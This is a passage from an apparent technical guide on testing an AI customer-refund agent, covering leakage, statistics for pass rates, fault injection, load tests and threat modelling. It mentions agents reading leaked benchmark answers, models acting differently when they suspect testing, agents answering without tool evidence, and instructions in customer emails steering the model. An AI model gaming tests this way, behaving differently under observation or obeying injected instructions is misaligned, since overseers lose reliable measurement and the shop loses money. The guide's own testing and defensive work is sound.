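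Freshness is harder to check for documents than for numbers. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) measures it by comparing the distribution of current data with a reference set. That comparison wouldn't catch an old returns policy that differs from the new one only in having "30 days" instead of "60 days". Code that checks the expiry dates planned in the FMEA would catch it.

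Leakage originally meant that information from the test data had reached the model during training. At the shop, it can also happen when a developer tries to improve the prompt by pasting in examples from the test set. Suppose the agent gets 2.5% of new requests wrong, above the 2% limit. If a quarter of the test requests are also in the prompt and the agent gets all of those right, the measured error rate falls to about 1.9%, and the agent appears to pass. The shop should set the test requests aside before anyone writes the prompt, and keep emails about the same case either all in the test set or all out of it, so that a near-copy of a test request doesn't end up in the prompt.

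If customers keep the terms that applied when they bought an item, the shop needs to keep old versions of its policy, because an agent that searches only the current one would give wrong answers about some earlier orders. The shop can store each version with the dates it applied, have the harness select the version for the order date, and test orders placed the day before and the day after a policy change.

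## Testing the whole system with repeated and varied runs

The refund agent can pass every test of its code and data and still make bad decisions, because those tests don't run the real model on a customer's request. To test its decisions, the shop connects the model to the harness, to a copy of the order database and to the payment provider's test environment. The shop then runs complete cases, from the customer's email to the final reply.

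### Choosing the requests

The shop starts with a random sample of, say, 1,000 past requests from the operating envelope, which it set aside before anyone wrote the prompt. If developers picked the requests, they would tend to pick problems they had already thought of. A random sample will miss rare cases, though. If one request in 2,000 mentions an injury, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of including none.

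The shop therefore adds cases for the severe failures in its FMEA, such as a kettle that gave someone a shock or a customer who falsely claims that a manager approved a refund, and it has to report their results separately. Suppose the agent gets 10 of the 1,000 sampled requests wrong and 20 of 100 added ones. The combined error rate of 2.7% would exceed the shop's 2% limit, even though the agent gets only 1% of ordinary requests wrong. The 20 failures still matter, because some could be severe enough to stop the release on their own.

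Every run should start from the same copy of the database and of the agent's memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that keeps information between runs becomes a different test subject from week to week, even if nobody updates it. At the shop, a note saved during one run could give the agent the answer in the next.

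The agent also mustn't be able to look up the expected answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results of Rabanser and colleagues' study, describes such leaks in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants. Agents could open a file that contained the answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. The shop has a similar problem with past requests because the order record now shows what staff decided, so the shop has to restore each order to its state when the email arrived.

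### Deciding whether a run passed

For the cracked kettle, the shop checks that the reply confirms the refund, that the payment log shows one payment of $64, and that the trajectory (the record of the agent's steps) shows an identity check and a policy lookup before the payment. It needs all three checks because a run can pass one and fail another.

Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect trajectories while debugging but rarely turn what they look for into automatic tests. Such tests should check the sequence of steps only where it matters. For example, the identity check has to come before the payment, but the agent may read the order before or after the policy. A test that required one exact sequence would fail many good runs.

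Code can check the payment and the steps, but a person or a second model has to judge the wording of the reply. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) defines a judge's reliability as how often its verdicts agree with reference verdicts, and warns that the estimate is only as good as the reference. Experienced staff at the shop could grade a few hundred replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their grades with those verdicts.

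The shop should compare the judge's verdicts with the staff's separately for good and bad replies. If 2% of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything will agree with staff 98% of the time. Missed failures also make the agent look better than it is. Suppose the judge misses one wrong outcome in five and never fails a good one. An agent that gets 2.5% of requests wrong will then appear to get 2.0% wrong, and the shop will release it.

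*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple questions graded by a model judge. When a model from another company reviewed the answers the judge had marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. The review covered only those answers, so it can't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues write their questions in families of one question and several close variants. They discarded 115 of the 251 families that people found easy (46%) after auditing them for ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. About the same share of tasks in τ-bench's original airline set were faulty. At the shop, two staff members could decide each test case independently. If they disagree, the case may be ambiguous or the policy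 unclear.

### Changing the request on purpose

Metamorphic testing reduces the need to know the correct output for each test. The tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and explains that one relation between inputs and outputs can check any number of automatically generated tests. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment shouldn't change the label.

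Agents can word a correct reply in many ways, so Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, compares the final state of the system instead of the text. For the refund agent, that means comparing decisions and payments:

| Change to the kettle request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reword the email but keep the facts | Same decision, same payment |
| Return the order's fields in another order, or dates in another format | Same decision, same payment |
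| Change the price on the order from $64 to $46 | Refund changes to $46 |
| Move the delivery date so that the returns period has just ended | Refund becomes a refusal |
| Add that the kettle gave someone a shock | Case goes to a person |

The last three relations are needed because an agent that refused every request would satisfy the first two. All five compare runs with each other, so they can miss a mistake that affects both runs equally, such as a misreading of the policy.

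The model's decisions also vary by chance, so one mismatch proves little. The shop should run both versions of the email several times. If the agent approves the original in five runs out of five and the reworded one in two out of five, the wording probably affects its decision.

Many requests take more than one email, so the tests also need someone to answer the agent's questions. τ-bench uses a second model to play the customer, with an identity, a history and a goal. The shop could instruct this model to play a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, who has a photo, and who gives her order number only if the agent asks for it. The shop could then run thousands of conversations without staff playing customers.

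But a simulated customer may be clearer and more patient than a real one, or may stray from its instructions and cause a failure that isn't the agent's fault. Rabanser and colleagues don't test how closely their simulated users resemble real ones. The shop can compare simulated conversations with real emails, and read the transcripts of failed runs to check whether the agent caused the failure.

### How many requests the shop needs

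If the agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent requests all pass is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

This chance falls just below 5% when *f* is 1% and *n* reaches 299. If the agent passes all 299 requests, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of requests or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The number of requests needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

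| Failure rate to rule out | Requests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A test that permits no failures will reject many good agents. An agent that gets 1% of requests wrong is well within the shop's 2% limit, but has only a 22% chance of handling 149 requests without a mistake. A larger test can allow some failures. With 1,000 requests, up to 12 wrong outcomes support an error rate below 2% at 95% confidence, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time.

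The shop's limit of 1 bad refund in 1,000 is much harder to test. The agent has to make about 3,000 refunds without a bad one, which takes 6,000 requests if half of them lead to a refund. An agent that makes one bad refund in 5,000 would still have a 45% chance of failing this test. The shop can test the policy gate much more easily by sending it thousands of scripted refunds, but this doesn't test how the system handles false claims that meet every rule in the gate.

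The team should set the number of requests and the permitted failures before it starts testing. If it keeps drawing new samples until one passes, a bad agent gets more chances to pass by luck. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. After fixing the agent, the team should test it on new requests, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

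### Why repeats can't replace new requests

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the agent always handles 95% of requests correctly and always mishandles the other 5%, perhaps because they involve two items in one order. If the shop tests 15 requests 20 times each, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 come from the difficult 5%. Repeating the easy requests would never reveal the problem, so the shop would see no failures in 300 runs and could wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. With 300 different requests, the chance of missing the problem would be less than one in a million.

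Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express this as a formula. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is:

(B + W/N) / M

*B* is the variance in true success rates between tasks. *W* is the average variance within a task, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate *p*. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Suppose the average success rate is 90%, *B* is 0.06 and *W* is 0.03. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is then:

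| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, once each | 100 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 100 requests, 10 times each | 1,000 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 requests, once each | 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points |

Even unlimited repeats of the same 100 requests would leave an error of 2.4 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from real use. If 200 of the shop's test requests concern one faulty batch of kettles, they provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated requests would.

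The shop should therefore test its two limits with different requests, counting each request once, and repeat a smaller set of requests to learn how the agent's failures are distributed.

### Measuring consistency

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, it equals *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. A 90% success rate therefore gives:

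pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@5 is 99.999%. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick the best attempt, as when tests show which version of a program works. The shop can't use it because the agent's first refund decision takes effect.

Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^k from repeated runs of a task by finding the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them contain no failure. The estimated pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, although 83% of the individual runs succeeded.

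Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

The result is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The following agents show how these measures differ:

| Success rates on ten tasks | Average success | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |
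| 100% on nine tasks, 0% on one | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0% on every task | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The shop handles most requests once, so the agents in the first two rows would make the same number of mistakes a month. But with the second agent, the shop could find the kind of request that always fails and send it to staff. The first agent's mistakes could occur on any request, and a customer who wrote in twice might get two different decisions.

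Outcome consistency means little without the success rate, as the last row shows. Princeton's *Benchmark* reports that the least and most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, although they answered 12.9% and 79.2% of questions correctly, respectively.

Small numbers of runs also distort the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it will average 0.2, because the runs rarely split evenly. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave every task with mixed results a 0. Under the corrected version, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

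### Confidence and robustness scores

An agent that recognised its own likely mistakes could pass those cases to staff. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They then scored calibration, which is how well these ratings match success. They grouped runs by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracted the weighted average of these gaps from 1.

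Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence in 80 runs and gets 64 of them right (80%). In another 20 runs, it states 60% confidence and gets 12 right (60%). The calibration score is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.92

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the ratings are useful. An agent that gets 76% of cases right and states 76% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its ratings to choose which cases to check. That requires discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse.

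Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to normal accuracy, capped at 1. If the agent gets 95% of the original emails right and 90% of the reworded ones, its score is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The ratio can make a serious loss look small. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% gives a score of 0.98, but it doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4% and takes the agent past the shop's limit. The shop should therefore report the failure rates next to the ratio.

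### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times and generated five rewordings of it. They also renamed data fields, changed date and time formats, and injected tool faults, which most agents handled well.

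Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Outcomes still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers, so a shop can't make its agent repeatable just by changing this setting.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination) and robustness. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability also rose less than accuracy over the two years. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to do a task.

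How far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability score. They counted consistent failure as consistency and measured robustness relative to each agent's own accuracy, so even the weakest agent scored 0.69 and had little room to rise. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.81. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89 for its successor. The failure rate fell by 48% and the shortfall from perfect reliability by 42%, which is nearly the same pace, although accuracy seems to have risen much faster. The evidence of a lag is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

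Agents were still sensitive to wording. On GAIA, robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent scored 0.88, so its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70% when the wording changed. Most of the strongest models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas a misread research question can send an agent on a different search. The refund agent's work is closer to the airline tasks.

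Some of the rewordings may not have been fair. GPT-4o wrote them, imitating hurried users with typos and abbreviations. One published example turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into a question about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A person should check that rewording a request hasn't made it easier or harder.

The study also included only 26 customer-service tasks. At 80% accuracy, the standard error could be as high as 8 percentage points, however many times the researchers ran each task. They used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness might give different results.

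### Whether better models make these tests unnecessary

The shop would still need repeated runs if it bought the most capable model, because more capable models aren't automatically reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the agents in the first two rows of the consistency table.

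In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but they concede that its progress isn't necessarily slow. Extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

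Newer results give the objection some support. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on problems that required tracing a fault to its cause. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, mainly made the agents more reliable. The share of cases solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

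Kelly and colleagues found the same tendency among 18 recent models. They counted a model as passing a question family only if it answered all four versions of the question correctly four times each. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right but still passed only 85.8% of families on average. People got 90.8% of single answers right on the original questions.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row would lower any imperfect model's score. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure was much higher, which suggests that the mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the results don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning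 helped much less than with text. This matters if the refund agent has to judge photos of cracked kettles.

Longer tasks leave more room for inconsistency. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks, running each task five times, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, had a pass^3 of 78.8%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models were more reliable at each step of a task, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task. Small error rates add up over several steps. If the refund agent takes five steps and can't recover from a mistake, each step has to succeed 99.6% of the time for the whole task to succeed 98% of the time.

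A more capable model will therefore probably make the refund agent more consistent, but the shop can't tell from a benchmark score whether the agent meets its limits. An agent that scores 98% on someone else's tasks could still issue 20 bad refunds in 1,000, and the benchmark doesn't test the shop's own policy, prompt or tools.

### What these tests can't cover

Past requests may not resemble future ones. The shop may start selling a new product, or customers may write differently once they realise software is answering them. Running the tests more often can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

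Teams also have no accepted way to measure how much of an agent's possible behaviour their tests cover. Huo and colleagues report that teams rely on their own methods, such as sampling trajectories and grouping similar requests. The shop could at least record which policy clauses, tools and kinds of decision its tests have covered, and write new cases for any they have missed.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these practices don't support broad claims about how an agent will behave in service. Narrower claims, limited to stated conditions and measured variation between runs, are easier to justify. The shop's claim therefore shouldn't extend beyond its operating envelope, for example to exchanges or telephone calls.

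Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour with real customers.

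## Testing under injected faults and heavy load

The refund agent could pass every test so far, with its outside services working, and still pay customers twice the first time the payment provider breaks down. Waiting for a real breakdown is a poor way to find out. Zhou and colleagues point out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in live service. The shop can instead cause the faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection.

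*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as testing a hypothesis about a system's resilience by injecting faults into the live system and observing what happens. For example, Netflix's ChaosMonkey shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones. A team that hasn't deployed its AI agent yet has no live system to test, so it starts with a copy.

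The team first measures the system's normal behaviour. It then states a hypothesis, such as "if the payment provider stops answering for ten minutes, no customer will receive two refunds". It injects one fault inside a boundary that limits the damage, observes the result, fixes any weakness it finds and repeats the experiment. If it injected two faults at once, it might not know which one caused a failure.

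### What to inject, and where

Standard tools for this work include Chaos Mesh, LitmusChaos and Gremlin. According to *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), Chaos Mesh can disrupt running programs, networks, storage and clocks. The shop could use such a tool to test whether the refund agent's harness recovers from a crash, but not to make the payment provider return last week's records. For that, the shop also needs a tool that changes the content of replies.

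A reply can arrive late or never arrive. It can be an explicit error, or invalid data that breaks the agreed format. It can also be wrong but plausible, which is the hardest kind to notice. The shop can inject faults like these in four places:

| Place | Fault that is easy to notice | Fault that looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Model reply | Provider returns an error | Reply stops early but still makes sense |
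| Tool call | Payment provider refuses the call | List of past refunds is two weeks old |
| Memory | Notes on the customer fail to load | Notes belong to another customer |
| Network | Order lookup hangs | Delayed reply reaches the wrong case |

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault affects every call until someone fixes the cause. A transient fault soon passes on its own, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. Retrying helps with a transient fault but not a permanent one.

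The results can be hard to interpret, even with a full log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 records from five agent systems, covering ten types of injected fault and some runs without any. Language models were poor at identifying the fault and locating it. For some faults, they did better when they could compare the record with a matching normal run. The shop should therefore save a normal run of every test case. It should also mark each injected fault in the log, as the tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues does.

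### Faults based on reported incidents

A team has to decide which faults to inject and in what proportions. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix on reported incidents. They used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through MCP. Most threads didn't describe a failure. The final profile came from the 13,824 that described one and gave a clear type and duration. Of these, 91% described permanent faults, 8% intermittent and under 1% transient. Explicit errors made up 71%.

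This profile reflects how often people report failures, which may differ greatly from how often tools fail in service. A developer will probably just retry after a two-second outage, but a tool that never works is worth reporting. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the profile as a stress test.

MCP-Injector sits between an agent and its tools. It can return an error, or it can delay, withhold or alter a tool's result. To produce plausible wrong data, it replaces about a third of the words in a result with other values of the same type. It usually draws a permanent fault at a run's first tool call, and that fault then affects every later call to any tool.

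The researchers tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. This made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another model scored the answers.

Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Unfinished runs explain little of this drop, because the score also fell from 8.26 to 3.53 among tasks that agents completed both with and without faults. The most common result, in 56% of the runs with faults, was a partly degraded answer.

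In the reasoning the researchers examined, the agents never worked out that a fault was permanent. One agent, denied access by all three of its car-price tools, noted that it could stop but kept trying. Some agents answered from memory instead. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. The same happened in 21 runs without faults, so the faults mainly revealed something the agents already did.

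The larger model was no more tolerant of injected faults than the smaller one. With faults, it kept no higher a percentage of its normal score and completed 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The results are uncertain enough that either model could have a modest advantage.

The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost about 4.3 points, and agents built with the other two frameworks lost roughly 0.9 points more. But one of those two made many more tool calls and encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their evidence about frameworks suggestive.

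### Why another study found almost no effect

Rabanser and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, and most of their 15 agents kept almost all of their normal accuracy. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 91% of faults drawn were permanent | New draw for every call |
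| Retries before the agent sees a fault | None | Up to three |
| Exposure | At least one fault in 88% of runs | About 2% of calls |
| Wrong, invalid or missing data | 19% of faults drawn | 10% of faults |
| Models | Two open models from one family | 15 commercial models |
| Measure | Judge's score out of 10 | Share of normal accuracy kept |

The duration of the faults and the automatic retries probably explain most of the gap. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the program that injects a fault also tries to recover from it before the agent sees anything. Its three attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is:

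0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

With faults on 20% of calls, the agent would see only about 2.1% of its calls fail. An agent that made ten calls would have an 81% chance of seeing no fault. If it did see one, it could call the tool again and would probably succeed. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that ordinary retries deal with brief faults, but weak evidence that the models do.

A permanent fault can also make a task impossible. No agent can find nearby places on a map if every request to the map service fails. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent told the user it couldn't use the search tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0. Some of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore reflects the loss of the tools, and the score doesn't separate this from poor recovery.

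The choice of measure also matters. Across both models, agents finished 98% of runs without faults and 93% of runs with faults. They kept 95% of their normal performance when measured by finished runs, but only 40% when measured by answer quality. Rabanser and colleagues counted correct results rather than finished runs, so the choice of measure can't account for the whole gap.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Rabanser and colleagues' 15 models included small, older ones such as GPT-4o mini, and both of Iannillo and colleagues' models averaged above 8 out of 10 on the fault-free runs they completed. Stronger models may still cope better with permanent faults. Neither study tested the other's pattern of faults, so this ranking of the causes is an inference.

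### Which faults do the most harm

Other experiments show more directly that the type of fault matters. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran five agent configurations through ten tests for each of twelve fault types. When the fault affected how a tool ran, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests, depending on the fault. When it affected the quality of the data the tool returned, they passed an average of only 4.2 to 5.2. The same agents faced both kinds of fault, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

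In August 2026, Tan, Sun and colleagues presented AgentChaos, which injects faults into the model's replies. Its 65 configurations include errors, timeouts, empty or cut-off replies, corrupted text and broken formats. They tested five agent systems with four models. Faults that persisted through a run did the most damage. Cut-off replies did more harm than outright errors, because agents typically retry after an error but may accept a partial reply as complete. Existing diagnostic methods identified cut-off replies correctly only 4.3% of the time.

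With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the success rates of four of the systems by 7 to 49 percentage points, depending on the system and benchmark. MapCoder, in which agents plan, write and debug code in sequence, lost the most. Sequential systems like this were also the most sensitive to when a fault occurred, and early faults did the most damage.

Gupta's benchmark ReliabilityBench combines faults with reworded requests. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures.

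In 320 of the episodes, Gupta injected faults into 15–20% of tool calls to compare the effects of different types:

| Faults injected | Episodes passed |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, which refuse requests from a client that has made too many, do the most harm. Some agents gave up on the task when they should have waited and tried again. But each figure covers only 80 episodes, and the difference between five failures under rate limits and one under timeouts could easily be chance.

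Gupta also reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 96.25% pass rate under mixed faults, and match the drops the paper gives elsewhere for reworded requests. The smaller effect implied by the pass rate seems more credible, and it fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that brief faults do little damage.

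### An experiment on the payment service

These results suggest that the shop should start with faults that last and look normal. The refund agent's policy gate is a good place to try one because it checks the payment provider's records for earlier refunds, and the team wants to know what happens if those records are out of date.

*Normal behaviour.* The team prepares 300 refund requests in the provider's test environment: 200 for items that haven't been refunded, 50 for items the agent refunded last week, and 50 for items staff refunded by hand. With everything working, the harness pays the first 200 and blocks the other 100.

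*Hypothesis.* If the provider's records are out of date, the harness will still not refund any item twice.

Whenever the gate requests the list of refunds, a small program between the harness and the provider returns a two-week-old copy. The experiment uses only test accounts, sends all email to an internal address and stops after 30 minutes. Scripted model replies request a refund in every case, so the results depend only on the harness and the provider.

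*Observation.* The team counts payments in the provider's log, which the fault doesn't affect, and finds 250 instead of 200. The harness blocked repeats of the agent's 50 earlier refunds because they were in its action ledger. It paid the staff's 50 refunds again because staff had issued them outside the ledger and without the agent's idempotency keys. At $64 each, the duplicates would have cost $3,200.

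To repair the fault, the shop makes staff refunds go through the same ledger and changes the gate to reject any list of refunds without a recent timestamp. The second change delays payments whenever the records are stale. At 10,000 refunds a month, two hours of stale records would delay payments to about 28 customers.

The team reruns the same experiment and expects at most 200 payments. It then makes the fault intermittent and tries delays, explicit errors and lost confirmations. It repeats some of these runs with the real model to check that the agent doesn't tell customers about refunds that the gate has held.

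Every request in the experiment met a fault, so the team has to estimate how often the fault will occur in service before it can compare these results with the release standard. If the payment provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 10 of the 10,000 monthly refunds will meet an outage. Paying all 10 twice would use up the shop's whole allowance of 1 bad refund in 1,000, while wrongly refusing all 10 would account for only 10 of the 400 wrong outcomes the shop permits.

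AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running tests at least monthly and setting acceptance criteria for each test scenario, including how much the service may degrade and how quickly it must recover. Other AWS guidance advises blocking a new version if it handles failures worse than the old one.

### Load, soak and rate-limit tests

Heavy traffic can cause failures even when every service is healthy. A load test sends as much work as the team expects at the busiest time. A soak test keeps the system busy for hours or days to reveal problems that build up slowly, such as memory filling up. A rate-limit test exceeds a supplier's quota to check that the harness waits instead of giving up or retrying at once.

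The shop normally receives 28 requests an hour. Suppose the rate rises to 280 after a holiday and each case takes a minute. On average, fewer than five cases will be in progress at once. If the model slows down and each case takes five minutes, the average rises to about 23.

The heaviest load may come just after an outage. If the model is unavailable for three hours in the busy period, when 280 cases arrive each hour, 840 will be waiting when it returns. If the provider allows 45 calls a minute and each case needs three, the harness can handle 900 cases an hour, but new cases keep arriving, so the backlog takes about 80 minutes to clear. It will take longer if refused calls count towards the quota and the harness retries them immediately. The team can test this by loading 840 saved requests into the queue and releasing them together.

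Under heavy load, claims can also get past the gate's limit on each customer's running total. Suppose the limit is $500 and a customer sends five claims at once. Five copies of the harness could each read a running total of $0 and pay $200, for a total of $1,000. Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because each claim is for a different item. The harness has to reserve each amount in the running total before it pays, and the team should test this with simultaneous claims.

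### Whether safety checks survive heavy traffic

Some AI systems use a second model to check replies for unsafe content, and these checks can be fast enough for busy services. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that one processor took 23.7 milliseconds per step to check 64 replies at once, 6.7% longer than for a single reply. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) met its target across the loads tested, with 90% of checks taking under 100 milliseconds.

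Some safety checks may never produce a result, a more serious problem than slowness and one that speed measurements can miss. In a load test of SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers, 18.38% of safety checks went missing with 64 simultaneous users because the server's standard memory clean-up had dropped them. With protected memory, no checks went missing in a six-hour run that produced 59.95 million output tokens (word fragments). These figures come from *Project Iris*, a post by the SGLang team and Reflection AI (November 30, 2026), and AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) summarises them.

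If the shop used such a check and lost results at that rate, about 3,700 of 20,000 replies would go out unchecked. The refund agent alone would rarely have 64 cases in progress, but the company that hosts its model serves many customers at once. A load test should compare the number of replies sent with the number of check results received. The harness should also hold any reply without a result, because otherwise a missing check looks the same as a passed one.

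Memory problems on a busy server can also expose one customer's data to another. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes an incident in which a configuration mismatch triggered an SGLang bug that exposed cache pages across separate requests. The cache holds the model's working data on text it has already processed. The shop can look for such leaks by running many simulated cases at once, since a test that runs them one at a time would miss the leaks. Each simulated customer's email would contain a different made-up code word, and the shop would search every reply for code words from other cases.

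## Testing against attackers

The tests so far estimate how often the refund agent fails when requests and faults arrive more or less by chance. An attacker looks for failures on purpose, for example by trying a hundred wordings of an undeserved refund request and reusing the one that works from other accounts.

If the attempts are independent, an agent that resists 99% of them still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers may do better, because each refusal hints at what to change. Attackers can also reuse wording that works. Even with the $500 limit on each customer's total, they could collect $25,000 through 50 accounts with recent orders. A test on randomly sampled requests can't rule this out, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

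### From assets to a ranked list of threats

Threat modelling starts with a list of assets, which are anything an attacker might want. The shop's assets are the refund money, customers' records, the keys to its payment and model accounts, and its ability to send email in its own name. The team then lists the entry points. Customers' emails and photos are the obvious ones, but an attacker could also use the notes field on an order, the policy documents, the agent's memory, tool replies, software packages or a staff laptop.

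Next, the team marks the trust boundaries on its dependency map, which are the points where data from someone the shop doesn't control reaches a part it relies on. A customer's email crosses one when the harness adds it to the model's context. The email is then text in the same context as the system prompt, and nothing reliably stops the model from following instructions in it. The team should therefore draw another boundary between the model and its tools, and treat any request the model makes after reading the email as if the customer had made it.

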